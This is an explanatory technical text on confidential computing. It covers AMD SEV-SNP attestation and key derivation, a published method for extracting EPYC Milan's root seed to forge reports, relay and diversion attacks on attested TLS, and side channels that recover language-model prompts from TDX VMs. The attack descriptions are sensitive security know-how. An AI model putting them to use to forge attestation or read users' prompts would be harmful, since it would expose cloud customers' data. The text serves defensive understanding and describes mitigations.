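
The customer needs a reference value, which it can calculate from copies of the same components and the number of virtual processors. The copies have to match byte for byte, because even a different compiler timestamp in one file changes the result.

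Customers can also have the secure processor check the measurement before the VM runs. The customer signs an *identity block* containing the expected measurement and settings, and the hypervisor supplies it at launch. The launch fails if the VM doesn't match. Reports from the VM include a hash of the customer's key, so a verifier can accept any VM whose identity block was signed with that key, much as it can use MRSIGNER in SGX. The block also contains an SVN for the VM's own software, which lets the verifier reject old releases.

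### Requesting a report

A program in the VM can request a report at any time. On Linux, it uses the SNP_GET_REPORT call, according to the kernel's *Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The request includes 64 bytes that the program chooses, usually a hash of a nonce and a public key.

The request has to pass through the hypervisor, so the VM encrypts it with a key from the secrets page. The encryption also detects changes, and numbering the messages prevents replay.

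The VM has one such key for each of its four privilege levels, and a report states the level it was requested for. If a VM has a security module at level 0, the module erases the level 0 key from the secrets page after start-up, so the main operating system can't obtain a report that appears to come from the module.

Since a 2024 revision of the firmware interface, the host can also request a report about a VM. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets the privilege-level field in these reports to a special value and the 64 bytes normally supplied by the caller to zeros. A verifier that checks for its nonce in those bytes will therefore reject a report that the host requested.

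### What the report contains

A report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. These are the main fields:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The 48-byte launch digest | A reference value |
| Policy | Rules for the VM, fixed at launch | Debugging off, and any other rules the customer requires |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the caller | The expected nonce and public key, or their hash |
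| Privilege level | 0 to 3, or the special value for the host | The level of the code it wants to trust |
| Chip ID | An identifier for the processor | A match with the certificate |
| TCB versions | SVNs of the secure processor's firmware and the microcode | At least a chosen minimum for each component |
| Platform information | Hardware settings and checks | Ciphertext hiding on, for example |
| Identity key hash | The key that signed the identity block, if there was one | The customer's key |

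As in SGX, the measurement doesn't cover the debug setting, so the verifier has to check it separately. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can use the secure processor to decrypt the VM's memory. Nobody can change the policy while the VM exists, and the policy stays with the VM if the host moves the VM to another server.

The policy can also require ciphertext hiding, forbid running two threads on one core, or set a minimum version for the firmware interface. The platform information shows which protections are on and whether the firmware has checked that no two addresses lead to the same memory. According to Asad and colleagues, version 5 of the report adds a list of the mitigations active at launch and a list of those active now. These lists are useful because a fix included in new firmware isn't necessarily switched on.

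### Certificates and the two signing keys

The secure processor normally signs with a *versioned chip endorsement key* (VCEK), an ECDSA key that belongs to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the chain that connects it to AMD:

`AMD root key → AMD SEV key → VCEK → attestation report`

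Each processor generation has its own root key and SEV key, with certificates that last 25 years. A VCEK certificate lasts seven years and lists the chip ID and the SVN of each firmware component. When a report arrives, the verifier:

1. reads the chip ID and versions from the report and gets the matching certificate, either from AMD's online service or from a stored copy
2. compares the root certificate with a copy it already trusts, since an attacker on the network could substitute a fake chain
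3. follows the signatures down to the VCEK and checks AMD's revocation list
4. confirms that the certificate and the report list the same chip and versions
5. checks the report's signature with the VCEK
6. compares the fields in the table with its own requirements.

AMD's service provides certificates and revocation lists but, unlike Intel's, doesn't rate firmware versions as up to date or outdated. Verifiers have to work out their own minimum versions from AMD's security bulletins.

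The service creates each VCEK certificate on request. AMD says the service will do this even for firmware AMD hasn't released yet, so that data centres can store the certificates before an update. However, the same document lists an error for versions above the latest one, so the service may refuse some of these requests. To certify a key for firmware that a chip has never run, AMD must be able to calculate the key itself. That suggests AMD keeps a copy of each chip's secret or something derived from it, much as Intel keeps root provisioning keys.

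Like Intel's PCK, a VCEK identifies the machine. A cloud provider that doesn't want to reveal the machine's identity can use a *versioned loaded endorsement key* (VLEK) instead. AMD holds a secret seed for the provider, uses it to derive key material for a particular firmware version, and encrypts that material so that only one chosen chip can decrypt it. The provider then loads the encrypted material into that chip.

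The VLEK has its own intermediate key below AMD's root. The VLEK certificate doesn't contain a chip ID, but AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) includes an identifier for the provider, which reveals the company running the machine. The attestation report also has a chip ID field, so a provider that wants to hide which chip it is using has to mask that field too.

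| | VCEK | VLEK |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the key | A secret in the chip | A seed that AMD holds for the provider |
| Identifies the chip | Yes | Not through the certificate |
| Identifies the provider | No | Yes |
| Depends on firmware versions | Yes | Yes |

Both keys show that AMD vouches for the machine, but the VLEK, as AMD describes it, isn't derived from anything unique to the chip. Someone who stole a VLEK from one server could therefore presumably impersonate the same provider's other servers, while a stolen VCEK would let them impersonate only one chip.

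### Deriving a key for each firmware version

An attacker who controls the host may be able to replace the secure processor's firmware with an older version that AMD signed before discovering a bug. On the first two versions of SEV, this could permanently defeat attestation because each chip had a single fixed signing key, the *chip endorsement key*, which every firmware version could use. An attacker could install vulnerable firmware, steal the key and then sign reports with any version number. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help, because the key stayed the same.

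SEV-SNP gives each firmware version a different key. The boot ROM, permanent code in the secure processor, starts the derivation from a *root seed* stored in the chip's fuses, which each hold one bit and can change only from 0 to 1. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reconstructed the calculation for Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first with SEV-SNP.

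SVNs run from 0 to 255. Writing *H* for the hash function and *T(v)* for the secret value at version *v*, the chain is:

`T(255) = root seed`

`T(v − 1) = H(T(v))`

So *T(v)* is the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times, and a higher version needs fewer hashes. The first software that the boot ROM loads is the bootloader. If its SVN is *v*, the boot ROM gives it two values:

- `S(v) = H(zeros || T(v))`, which leads to the key for this version
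- `T(v − 1)`, which leads to the keys for older versions

The boot ROM then blocks further reads of the root seed until the machine next powers up. Suppose version 3 of the bootloader has a serious bug that version 4 fixes.

| Bootloader | Hashes from the root seed to T(v) | Receives | Can calculate | Cannot calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 251 | S(4) and T(3) | S(3), S(2) and older | S(5) and newer |
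| Version 3 | 252 | S(3) and T(2) | S(2), S(1) and older | S(4) and newer |

Version 4 computes S(3) by putting the zeros in front of T(3) and hashing the result once. Version 3 would need T(4) to compute S(4), but it has only T(2), which is T(4) hashed twice. An attacker who takes over version 3 would therefore have to reverse the hash function to compute S(4).

The zeros keep the keys distinct from the chain values. Without them, S(4) would equal T(3), and anyone with a copy of S(4) could hash it to get S(3). Asad and colleagues write that the VCEK for one version doesn't reveal the VCEK for any other. This holds against someone who has only the finished key, but an attacker running code in the firmware also has the chain value and can derive the older keys.

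The calculation then repeats for the SEV firmware, with S(v) in place of the root seed, and again for the microcode, starting from the result of the firmware chain. The final value determines the VCEK. With bootloader version 4, SEV firmware version 20 and microcode version 200, the three chains take 251, 235 and 55 hashes, not counting the padded hash at the end of each.

A compromised bootloader has the starting value for the SEV firmware's chain, so it can derive keys for every version of the SEV firmware and microcode, but not for a newer bootloader. A verifier therefore needs a separate minimum version for each component, because a high SEV firmware version proves little if the bootloader is old.

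### Updates and old keys

AMD lets new firmware derive old keys partly to support sealing. A VM can request from the secure processor a storage key based on the VCEK and a chosen firmware version, so it can still decrypt its old data after a firmware update.

The other is that verifiers may not yet have certificates for the new VCEK when a host installs new firmware. Each report therefore contains four TCB versions:

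- *current*, the version now running
- *committed*, the version below which the firmware refuses to be rolled back
- *reported*, the version used to derive the signing key
- *launch*, the version running when the VM started or arrived from another server

Suppose a host updates its firmware from version 3 to version 4 without restarting its VMs. Version 4 is provisional at first, so the host can still go back to version 3, and reports are still signed with version 3's key. Once the host commits to version 4, it can start using the new key, or keep reporting version 3 until its customers have the new certificates. The hypervisor chooses the reported version, but the firmware rejects any version higher than the one installed.

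Verifiers should check the reported version against their minimum. An attacker with version 3's key could write any number in the "current" field, but that key's certificate would still list version 3.

Customers can also use version checks to see whether a fix is in place. When AMD fixed a flaw that let a host administrator load malicious microcode, some machines also needed new SEV firmware before they could attest to the fix. AMD told customers that their VMs could then confirm the fix through the attestation report.

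### Extracting the root seed on EPYC Milan

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a way to extract it from EPYC Milan using software alone, which they tested on EPYC 7413 processors. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. A provider's administrator can often replace that firmware remotely, through the small management computer built into most servers. Earlier researchers had extracted the seed only by disturbing the chip's voltage, which requires opening the machine.

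The first part of the attack, *MilanLaunchy*, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. AMD encrypted some of its early Milan firmware and signed the encrypted file, not the decrypted program. All Milan chips share the key that protects the file's decryption key. An attacker who obtains this shared key from any one chip can change how the signed file decrypts, so the secure processor accepts the signature but runs the attacker's code.

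AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's SVN, but it couldn't change the boot ROM, which still accepts the old firmware. An attacker can therefore always downgrade a Milan server and run MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin still consider the 2021 fix effective against this attack on its own. The compromised bootloader receives key material only for the lowest version, and the hash chain prevents it from deriving the newer keys.

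The second part, *BadFuse*, gets around the chain by going back to its start. The boot ROM blocks later code from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but the chip doesn't stop that code from writing to the security fuses. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this:

- They could make the chip trust their own signing key in place of AMD's. It would then accept their firmware with an SVN of 255, for which the chain applies no hashes at all.
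- They could change the seed's own fuses and observe whether the resulting VCEK changed, which gradually revealed the original seed.

With the seed, an attacker can derive that chip's VCEK for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. The attacker can then use an ordinary computer to sign reports containing any measurement, policy and report data. A customer could receive a report showing the right software, debugging off and the latest firmware, and then send secrets to a program that isn't running in a TEE. The report's signature would verify against AMD's certificates because it was made with a genuine key.

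Raising the minimum version doesn't help, because the attacker can sign for the new minimum too. The VLEK may not be safer on these machines. Shen and Qin say that the VCEK protects the VLEK's delivery to the chip, so the VLEK relies on the same secret.

### AMD's response and newer processors

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. The attack also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation processors, for which AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the stored firmware. The bulletin doesn't mention BadFuse. In a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said its internal expert saw no need for action on BadFuse, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a known vulnerability.

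That reply doesn't answer the main objection, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile host, and a hostile host can install the old firmware. The 2021 fix was adequate only because an attacker on old firmware couldn't access the newer keys, and BadFuse makes that access possible.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on the fourth and fifth EPYC generations, Genoa and Turin, because their secure processors also check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it. The published tests don't show whether those chips protect their fuses from being written. If they don't, another way of running code on the secure processor could expose their seeds as well.

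This concern is more than theoretical. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August after another report from Shen, describes flaws that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor in Milan, Genoa and Turin servers. AMD considers this outside SEV-SNP's threat model but has released fixes. AMD doesn't say in the bulletin whether such code could reach the root seed. A verifier can recognise the fix by a bit in the attestation report's platform information. On Milan, it can't rely on the bootloader's SVN because AMD didn't raise it for this fix.

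For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the fuses that hold the seed and removing the option to replace AMD's signing key. AMD could also derive each key from a hash of the firmware instead of just its security version number (SVN). Malicious firmware claiming version 255 would then get a different key than AMD's firmware does. But new firmware could no longer derive old keys, and releases with the same SVN would no longer share a key.

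None of these changes would repair a Milan server. Customers who need protection from the host can refuse all reports from Milan. This is easy to enforce because each generation has its own root key, so a verifier that doesn't trust Milan's root certificate will reject a forged Milan report whatever version it lists. Refusing Milan reports doesn't stop forgeries that need no seed, such as those Schlüter and colleagues produced by corrupting a server's start-up.

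## What a valid attestation report proves and what it does not

A valid attestation report proves that someone used a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a particular set of values. A customer who then sends a secret to the machine is assuming much more, namely that the secret will be safe there. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The signing key exists only in genuine hardware.
2. The firmware versions in the report have no known exploitable flaw.
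3. The measurement belongs to code that someone has judged good.
4. The machine is still running the code it measured.
5. The customer's connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.
6. Nobody hostile can touch that machine.

A report can pass every check even if one of these premises is false. Premise 1 requires that neither the manufacturer nor the chip leak the chip's secrets. It failed on EPYC Milan when Shen and Qin extracted the root seed. Premise 6 requires locked rooms and honest staff, because someone with access to the server could attach an interposer to its memory. The customer can do more about the other four premises.

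### Premise 2: firmware without known flaws

A valid attestation report does not prove that a machine's firmware is secure. Firmware that seemed safe in January may have a published flaw by March, even if nothing on the machine has changed. Researchers usually report a flaw to the manufacturer privately, and until a fix is ready, even the newest firmware is vulnerable and verifiers accept it. After the flaw is published, verifiers may still accept the vulnerable firmware for a grace period to give machine owners time to install the fix.

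SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, found that vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public. It examined two commercial products: the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transaction contents private, and PowerDVD, which plays copy-protected Blu-ray discs. Both suppliers had to choose between locking out users with outdated machines and accepting machines with known flaws.

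The enclaves on the Secret Network all shared one master key, so researchers needed only one vulnerable machine that the network still accepted. They extracted the key, which could decrypt private transactions back to the start of the chain. Stricter checks could keep such machines out in future, but anyone could already copy the old transactions from the public blockchain.

A verifier can shorten the exposure by requesting Intel's early data or by setting its own minimum versions for AMD. But it can't reject a version for a flaw that only the finders and the manufacturer know about.

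### Premise 3: code that someone has judged good

A measurement is a hash, so it does not show whether the code is any good. The verifier needs a reference value to compare it with, and the simplest source is the software's publisher. But a customer who relies on the publisher's value confirms only that the machine runs what the publisher intended.

To go further, the customer or an auditor has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the measured file. Confirming this requires a *reproducible build*, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Ordinary builds often don't, because compilers insert dates, file paths and other details of the machine they run on.

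The reviewer also has to decide what the code should do. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025) proposes that researchers run their published analyses in a TEE, so that journals can check a proof of the run instead of repeating it. Li notes that the proof doesn't show whether the code follows the method described in the researchers' paper.

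Keeping the list of reference values current takes a lot of work. On SEV-SNP, a company with three firmware versions, four kernels and five sizes of VM has 60 valid measurements, and each new kernel adds 15. CoRIM, a draft standard format, would let suppliers publish reference values that software can read automatically, but few suppliers were publishing any by the end of 2025.

In a survey by the research firm IDC, published in December 2025, 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, and 84% cited validating attestation as a top challenge. Many organisations probably run confidential VMs without knowing which measurement to expect, though these figures don't show how many check measurements.

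### Transparency logs and Private Cloud Compute

A publisher can make its releases easier to audit by recording each measurement in a *transparency log*, a public list that the operator can add to but can't alter or shorten without detection. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, and signs that hash.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each layer, and the client recomputes the root. With a million entries, this proof needs only 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A dishonest operator could still show one log to a victim and another to everyone else, so outsiders need to compare the roots that different users receive.

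Apple uses a transparency log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It publishes every production build in the log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple has also released a virtual research environment where outsiders can run and examine the server software.

Apple could still publish a malicious build, but it would have to do so where any researcher might find it. It could not quietly send one user's requests to a server running special software. This deters an attack only if people inspect the builds. As with Signal's app, outsiders also have to inspect the software on users' devices that checks the log.

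### Premise 4: what runs now is what the machine measured

A measurement describes code at the moment it loads. If an intruder exploits a bug in a web server inside a SEV-SNP VM and starts running commands, a report requested after the break-in contains the same launch measurement as one from before, because that measurement stays the same for the life of the VM. A fresh nonce proves that the report is new, but the measurement in it may be months old.

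Developers can extend the launch measurement to cover a read-only disk by hashing its blocks into a tree and putting the root hash in the kernel's command line, which is part of the measurement. The kernel then checks each block against the tree when reading it.

A TDX VM's operating system can measure software that starts later by extending one of the VM's four runtime registers with the hash of each program before starting it. This detects an unexpected program, but not an intruder who takes over an approved program without loading a new file. It also relies on the operating system to keep recording the hashes accurately.

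Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, runs containers (packaged applications) in confidential VMs and uses a policy to decide which container images may start. Versions from 1.14.0 up to, but not including, 1.23.1 generated policies that failed to detect some image substitutions. Even without an intruder inside the VM, the base system could therefore be what the customer expected while the application was something else. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

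A customer with a long-lived connection can request new evidence at intervals. This limits how long a detectable change goes unnoticed, but any secret the customer sent before the change may already be exposed.

### Premise 5: the connection ends in the attested machine

Most services protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind https. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that moving a service into a confidential VM doesn't determine where its TLS connections end. If they end at a load balancer outside the VM, the load balancer handles the customer's data in plaintext, even if the VM's attestation report is valid.

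*Channel binding* is meant to rule this out. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines it as ensuring that the party on the connection is the one that went through attestation. *Attested TLS* protocols do this by combining attestation with connection setup. Many send the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. Intel's RA-TLS, for example, puts the evidence in the server's certificate to minimise changes to existing TLS software, according to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018).

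### Diversion to another machine

An ordinary TLS certificate shows who a server belongs to, such as a particular bank. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that attested TLS protocols omitted this check. RA-TLS and a related proposal at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, send attestation evidence in place of the normal certificate. The client learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker who can redirect network traffic can therefore send the client to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

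Diverting a connection to another machine does little harm if that machine is secure. But the attacker could buy a server, install the service's published software on it and use an interposer to break its TEE. If a hospital then tried to send records to its cloud provider, the attacker could divert the connection to this server. The server's attestation report would have the right measurement and firmware versions and a genuine signature. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could endanger every attested TLS connection. Reproducible builds make the attacker's job slightly easier, since anyone can produce the expected image.

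The client can prevent this by checking the server's ordinary identity as well as its evidence. Both checks must apply to the same endpoint, or an attacker could combine one machine's certificate with another's report. Reddy (2026) notes that verifiers often check the evidence and the private key independently, and published an IETF draft in March to address this gap. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes TLSLatch, which keeps the normal identity check and ties the evidence to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library.

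### Seven bindings and the relay attack

A *relay attack* exploits evidence that is not tied closely enough to the connection. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computations on private data, used a typical design until 2026. As in the Signal example, the client sent a nonce, and the program in the TEE put a hash of the nonce and a new public key in its report data. The program then sent the report inside its TLS certificate so that the client could check it during the handshake (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, *TLS and TEEs*).

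The hash stops an attacker from presenting the report with their own key. But an attacker who has the TEE's private TLS key can forward the nonce to the TEE, present the resulting report, and complete the handshake in the TEE's place. All the client's checks will still pass.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices of report data with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Their model allowed the private TLS key to leak. They asked whether each choice tied the evidence to the connection's secrets at three levels:

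- *Level 1:* the shared secret from the key exchange
- *Level 2:* the client's handshake key, which encrypts the rest of the handshake
- *Level 3:* the client's application key, which encrypts the customer's data

A binding that reaches one level also reaches the levels below it. The table follows the summary in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) and adds Meta's original design from *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026). The "early exporter" is a value that TLS derives early in the handshake.

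| Report data | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter | – | 1 |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
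| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An early IETF draft | 1 |

All seven allowed relay attacks. The researchers' proposal, which changes the message in which the server proves it holds its private key, reaches level 2. Level 3 seems out of reach during the handshake because the server has to send its evidence before its last message, and TLS derives the application key from a record of the handshake that includes that message.

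Post-handshake attestation avoids the problem by running after the connection is established. The client sends a nonce through the connection, and the TEE returns evidence that covers both the nonce and a value derived from the connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has two separate connections with different secrets, so evidence from one doesn't match the other. Sardar and colleagues believe this can reach level 3. It adds one round trip, and the client must not send its own secrets until the check is complete.

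### Affected systems and the IETF's response

The relay flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) classifies the attack as complex and requiring local access, and lists no complete workaround. The security firm Trail of Bits had earlier reviewed Meta's Private Processing without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, that review didn't use formal methods.

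By late November, Cocos AI and another supplier, Privasys, had moved to post-handshake attestation, and the Confidential Computing Consortium had archived its prototype. Sardar and colleagues still list Contrast and Private Processing as vulnerable. They also count 20 published CVEs against attestation during the handshake, but that total includes other kinds of bugs, such as key storage and parsing bugs, so it is a poor measure of how serious the binding problem is.

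Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but say that their old protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE. This is a fair point, because an attacker who can read that key from a TEE's memory can probably read the customer's data there too, and Cocos AI used a new key for every connection. But poor random numbers can also expose keys without anyone breaking into the TEE. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) cite AMD Zen 5 processors, on which some random-number instructions could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Diversion seems the greater practical danger, since the attacker can choose which machine to break and work on it in private.

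Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, rejects press reports that confidential computing itself is broken, because the flaw is in the protocol, not the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells an alternative in which a TEE receives a shared secret only after passing attestation, then uses it to authenticate its connections. He says this makes diversion impossible because an impostor can't attest. But a compromised machine with a genuine TEE and the right software can attest, so the service that hands out the secret would still have to check whose machine it is.

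The IETF now has a working group for attested TLS, called SEAT. Its charter includes formal analysis, which *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes as a first for the organisation. The original IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026, but a successor still attests during the handshake, with an optional second round afterwards. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, Eric Rescorla objected that the successor added a message and changed how TLS derives keys, which the charter forbids. He said he had no opinion on its security.

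Sardar and his co-authors favour a rival draft in which attestation happens only after the handshake. Sardar helped write that draft, so he has a stake in the outcome, although other participants have reproduced his results. The group has not settled on a standard.

### Proving whose machine it is, and where

If a client could check who operated the attested machine, it could reject a server in an attacker's workshop. AMD's VLEK certificates already identify the cloud provider, and a verifier can reject any chip that is not on a list. Contrast has offered an optional check of hardware identifiers since version 1.16.0, but Sardar and colleagues object that users then have to trust Edgeless Systems to supply the correct identifiers.

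*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to show that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, whatever make of TEE it uses. If that organisation keeps attackers away from its servers, a diverted connection can't end at a machine that someone has physically tampered with. The paper argues that this also counters relay attacks.

Network delay can give evidence of where a machine is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 1 millisecond of the request came from at most 100 km away. An attacker can add delay but can't remove it. However, the machine needs time to sign its reply, and if the client allows 10 milliseconds for this, the limit grows by 1,000 km. The test also assumes that nobody has copied the signing key to a closer machine.

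Neither kind of evidence shows who can enter the server room. A customer worried about outsiders gains a lot from knowing that a server belongs to a reputable cloud provider, but one worried about the provider's own staff gains almost nothing.

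## Side-channel attacks on enclaves and confidential VMs

In a side-channel attack on a TEE, the attacker infers secrets from the way the protected program uses hardware that it shares with other software, such as caches, without decrypting protected memory or getting past an access check. Roche's attack on the YubiKey followed the same principle but needed a probe next to the chip, whereas a hostile host can mount the attacks below in software. The VM's attestation report still looks normal during such an attack, because the VM is running the measured code on genuine hardware.

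### What a hostile host can observe

On an ordinary cloud server, the side-channel attacker is usually another customer whose VM shares the processor. The attacker can time their own VM's memory accesses and guess from the delays what other programs are doing. But they can't choose when the victim runs, and unrelated programs add noise to the timings.

The host has far more control. It allocates the victim's memory, picks the core the victim runs on and can keep other programs off that core. It can also interrupt the victim at a chosen moment, take a measurement and let the victim continue.

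In the extreme case, called *single-stepping*, the host repeatedly sets a timer to interrupt the victim after about one instruction. Even the number of steps can reveal a secret, for example if a program runs twelve instructions when a key bit is 1 and nine when it is 0. *DNN Latency Sequencing* used single-stepping to work out the number and types of layers in neural networks running in SGX enclaves. The SEV-Step tool enables single-stepping on AMD processors, and according to Unmitigated Risk, the TDXdown attack showed that it was possible on TDX too.

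Intel responded in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module with a countermeasure that stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. *TDXploit* then showed how to predict the countermeasure's behaviour using a second confidential VM that the attacker controls. The resulting attack stepped correctly more than 99.99% of the time, a higher rate than without the countermeasure.

### Page faults, cache lines and constant-time code

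Single-stepping is slow, and an attacker can often learn enough by tracking which parts of memory a program uses. The host can block a VM's access to a 4 KB page. When the VM next touches the page, it stops with a page fault, and the host sees which page caused it. The host then restores access to that page, blocks the others and waits for the next fault.

Suppose a program makes RSA signatures by raising a number to a secret power. For each bit of the secret, it squares a running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies that result by the original number. If the code for squaring is on page S and the code for multiplying is on page M, the host might record this sequence:

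`S M S S M`

Each S begins a new bit, and an M after it means that the bit is 1. The three bits are therefore 1, 0 and 1.

In TDX, only the TDX module can change the page tables for private memory, which should make it harder for the hypervisor to track a VM's page accesses. But the module gives the hypervisor a command to block pages, which it needs to reorganise memory and move VMs between servers. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) used that command to record which pages a confidential VM accessed.

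They also found ways to locate a memory access more precisely, to within one 64-byte cache line. A hypervisor that tries to read a VM's private memory gets only a fixed value, but the time the attempt takes depends on whether the VM has recently used that line. On one Xeon processor, the attempt took about 350 clock cycles for an unused line and at least 150 more if the VM had just read it. Another of their methods doesn't require a timer.

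*Constant-time code* prevents both kinds of observation from revealing the secret. The programmer writes it so that secret data never affects which instructions run or which addresses they access. The RSA program could multiply for every bit and discard the result when the bit is 0, so the host would see `S M S M S M` for any three bits. The program must also choose which result to keep without branching. If half the bits of an *n*-bit secret are 1, the original program takes *n* squarings and about *n*/2 multiplications, or about 1.5*n* operations. The constant-time version takes 2*n*, about a third more.

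Cryptographic libraries have used such techniques for years, but most other software never has. Hornetz and colleagues tested their tool on an old form of AES in OpenSSL that looks up values in tables and is off by default. In the best case, the tool revealed part of a key byte in 89 milliseconds, with a success rate of 100%.

### Reading prompts from a TDX machine

Language models process text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into pieces and looks up their numbers in a large table made up of many short lists. A public hash function selects the list for each piece, and the tokenizer goes through that list until it finds a match.

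An attacker who can see where each of the tokenizer's vocabulary searches stops can read the prompt one token at a time. In one model's vocabulary, for example, "PAINT" comes before "Hello" in the same list, so if the tokenizer visits both entries and stops, the token is "Hello".

Hornetz and colleagues did this to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, inside a TDX VM. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens spread across 2,175 pages, so a page fault alone leaves about 59 candidates. The cache line usually narrows these down to one or a few, and the known layout of the lists helps choose among them.

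The attacker must first find the table in the VM's memory by sending about 4,000 prompts, which took around six hours. After that, each victim's prompt needs to pass through the tokenizer only once. The researchers tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions, using a small language model to remove leftover fragments from the recovered text, and on 500 invented personal profiles without that clean-up.

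| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question during the attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |

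A user would barely notice the delay. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and many private models reuse the vocabulary of a public one. Running the model on a GPU with its own memory protection doesn't help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor.

The test setup was simpler than a commercial service, since the VM had one virtual processor and the victim program handled prompts from a single source. Many simultaneous users would probably make the traces harder to separate. The attacker must also be able to send prompts to the same running program as the victim, and must locate the table again whenever that program restarts.

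Turning off hyper-threading is a common defence against cache attacks, but it reduces the server's capacity. It also doesn't stop this attack, because the host can check the cache on the victim's own core while the victim waits after a page fault.

### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

A more reliable fix is an *oblivious* table, whose access patterns look the same whatever the program is searching for. When Hornetz and colleagues put the Llama vocabulary into one, lookups became 53 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, much less time than the model needs to answer a short prompt. *OTRO* (2026) also describes oblivious memory as the natural defence for tokenizers.

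Every entry in the table has the same fixed size, so developers have to set a maximum token length. A limit of 32 bytes excluded 3,976 of Llama's tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of a large sample of Wikipedia text. A limit of 8 bytes excluded about 10% of the tokens in the sample, and splitting those into smaller pieces takes extra lookups.

Fixing the tokenizer protects only that component. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered prompts and answers from a TDX VM by observing the model's own calculations. In many models, most neurons in a layer produce zero for any given token. Some programs save time by not loading those neurons' weights, so the pages they load depend on the text.

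Jo and colleagues monitored just 100 neurons in the first layer. Using their own copy of the model, they tested likely next words until one produced the pattern of active neurons they had observed. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. When the victim had customised the model with a private add-on, monitoring 400 neurons was enough.

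Unlike TDXRay, this attack doesn't require sending prompts to the victim's service, but it needs the weights of the underlying model and works only on services that skip inactive neurons. An operator can stop skipping them, but then loses the reduction in computation, which Jo and colleagues cite as 32% for one model with 6.7 billion weights.

### Transient execution: Foreshadow and Skyfall

Constant-time code relies on the processor to keep the values themselves secret. *Transient execution* attacks break that assumption. To save time, a processor starts some instructions before it finishes checking whether they are allowed, and discards their results if a check fails. But the discarded instructions may already have changed the cache.

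An attacker can arrange for a forbidden byte to reach an instruction that the processor will later cancel. The instruction uses the byte to choose which of 256 cache lines to load, and that line stays in the cache after the instruction is cancelled. The attacker then times a load from each line and learns the byte from which one is fastest.

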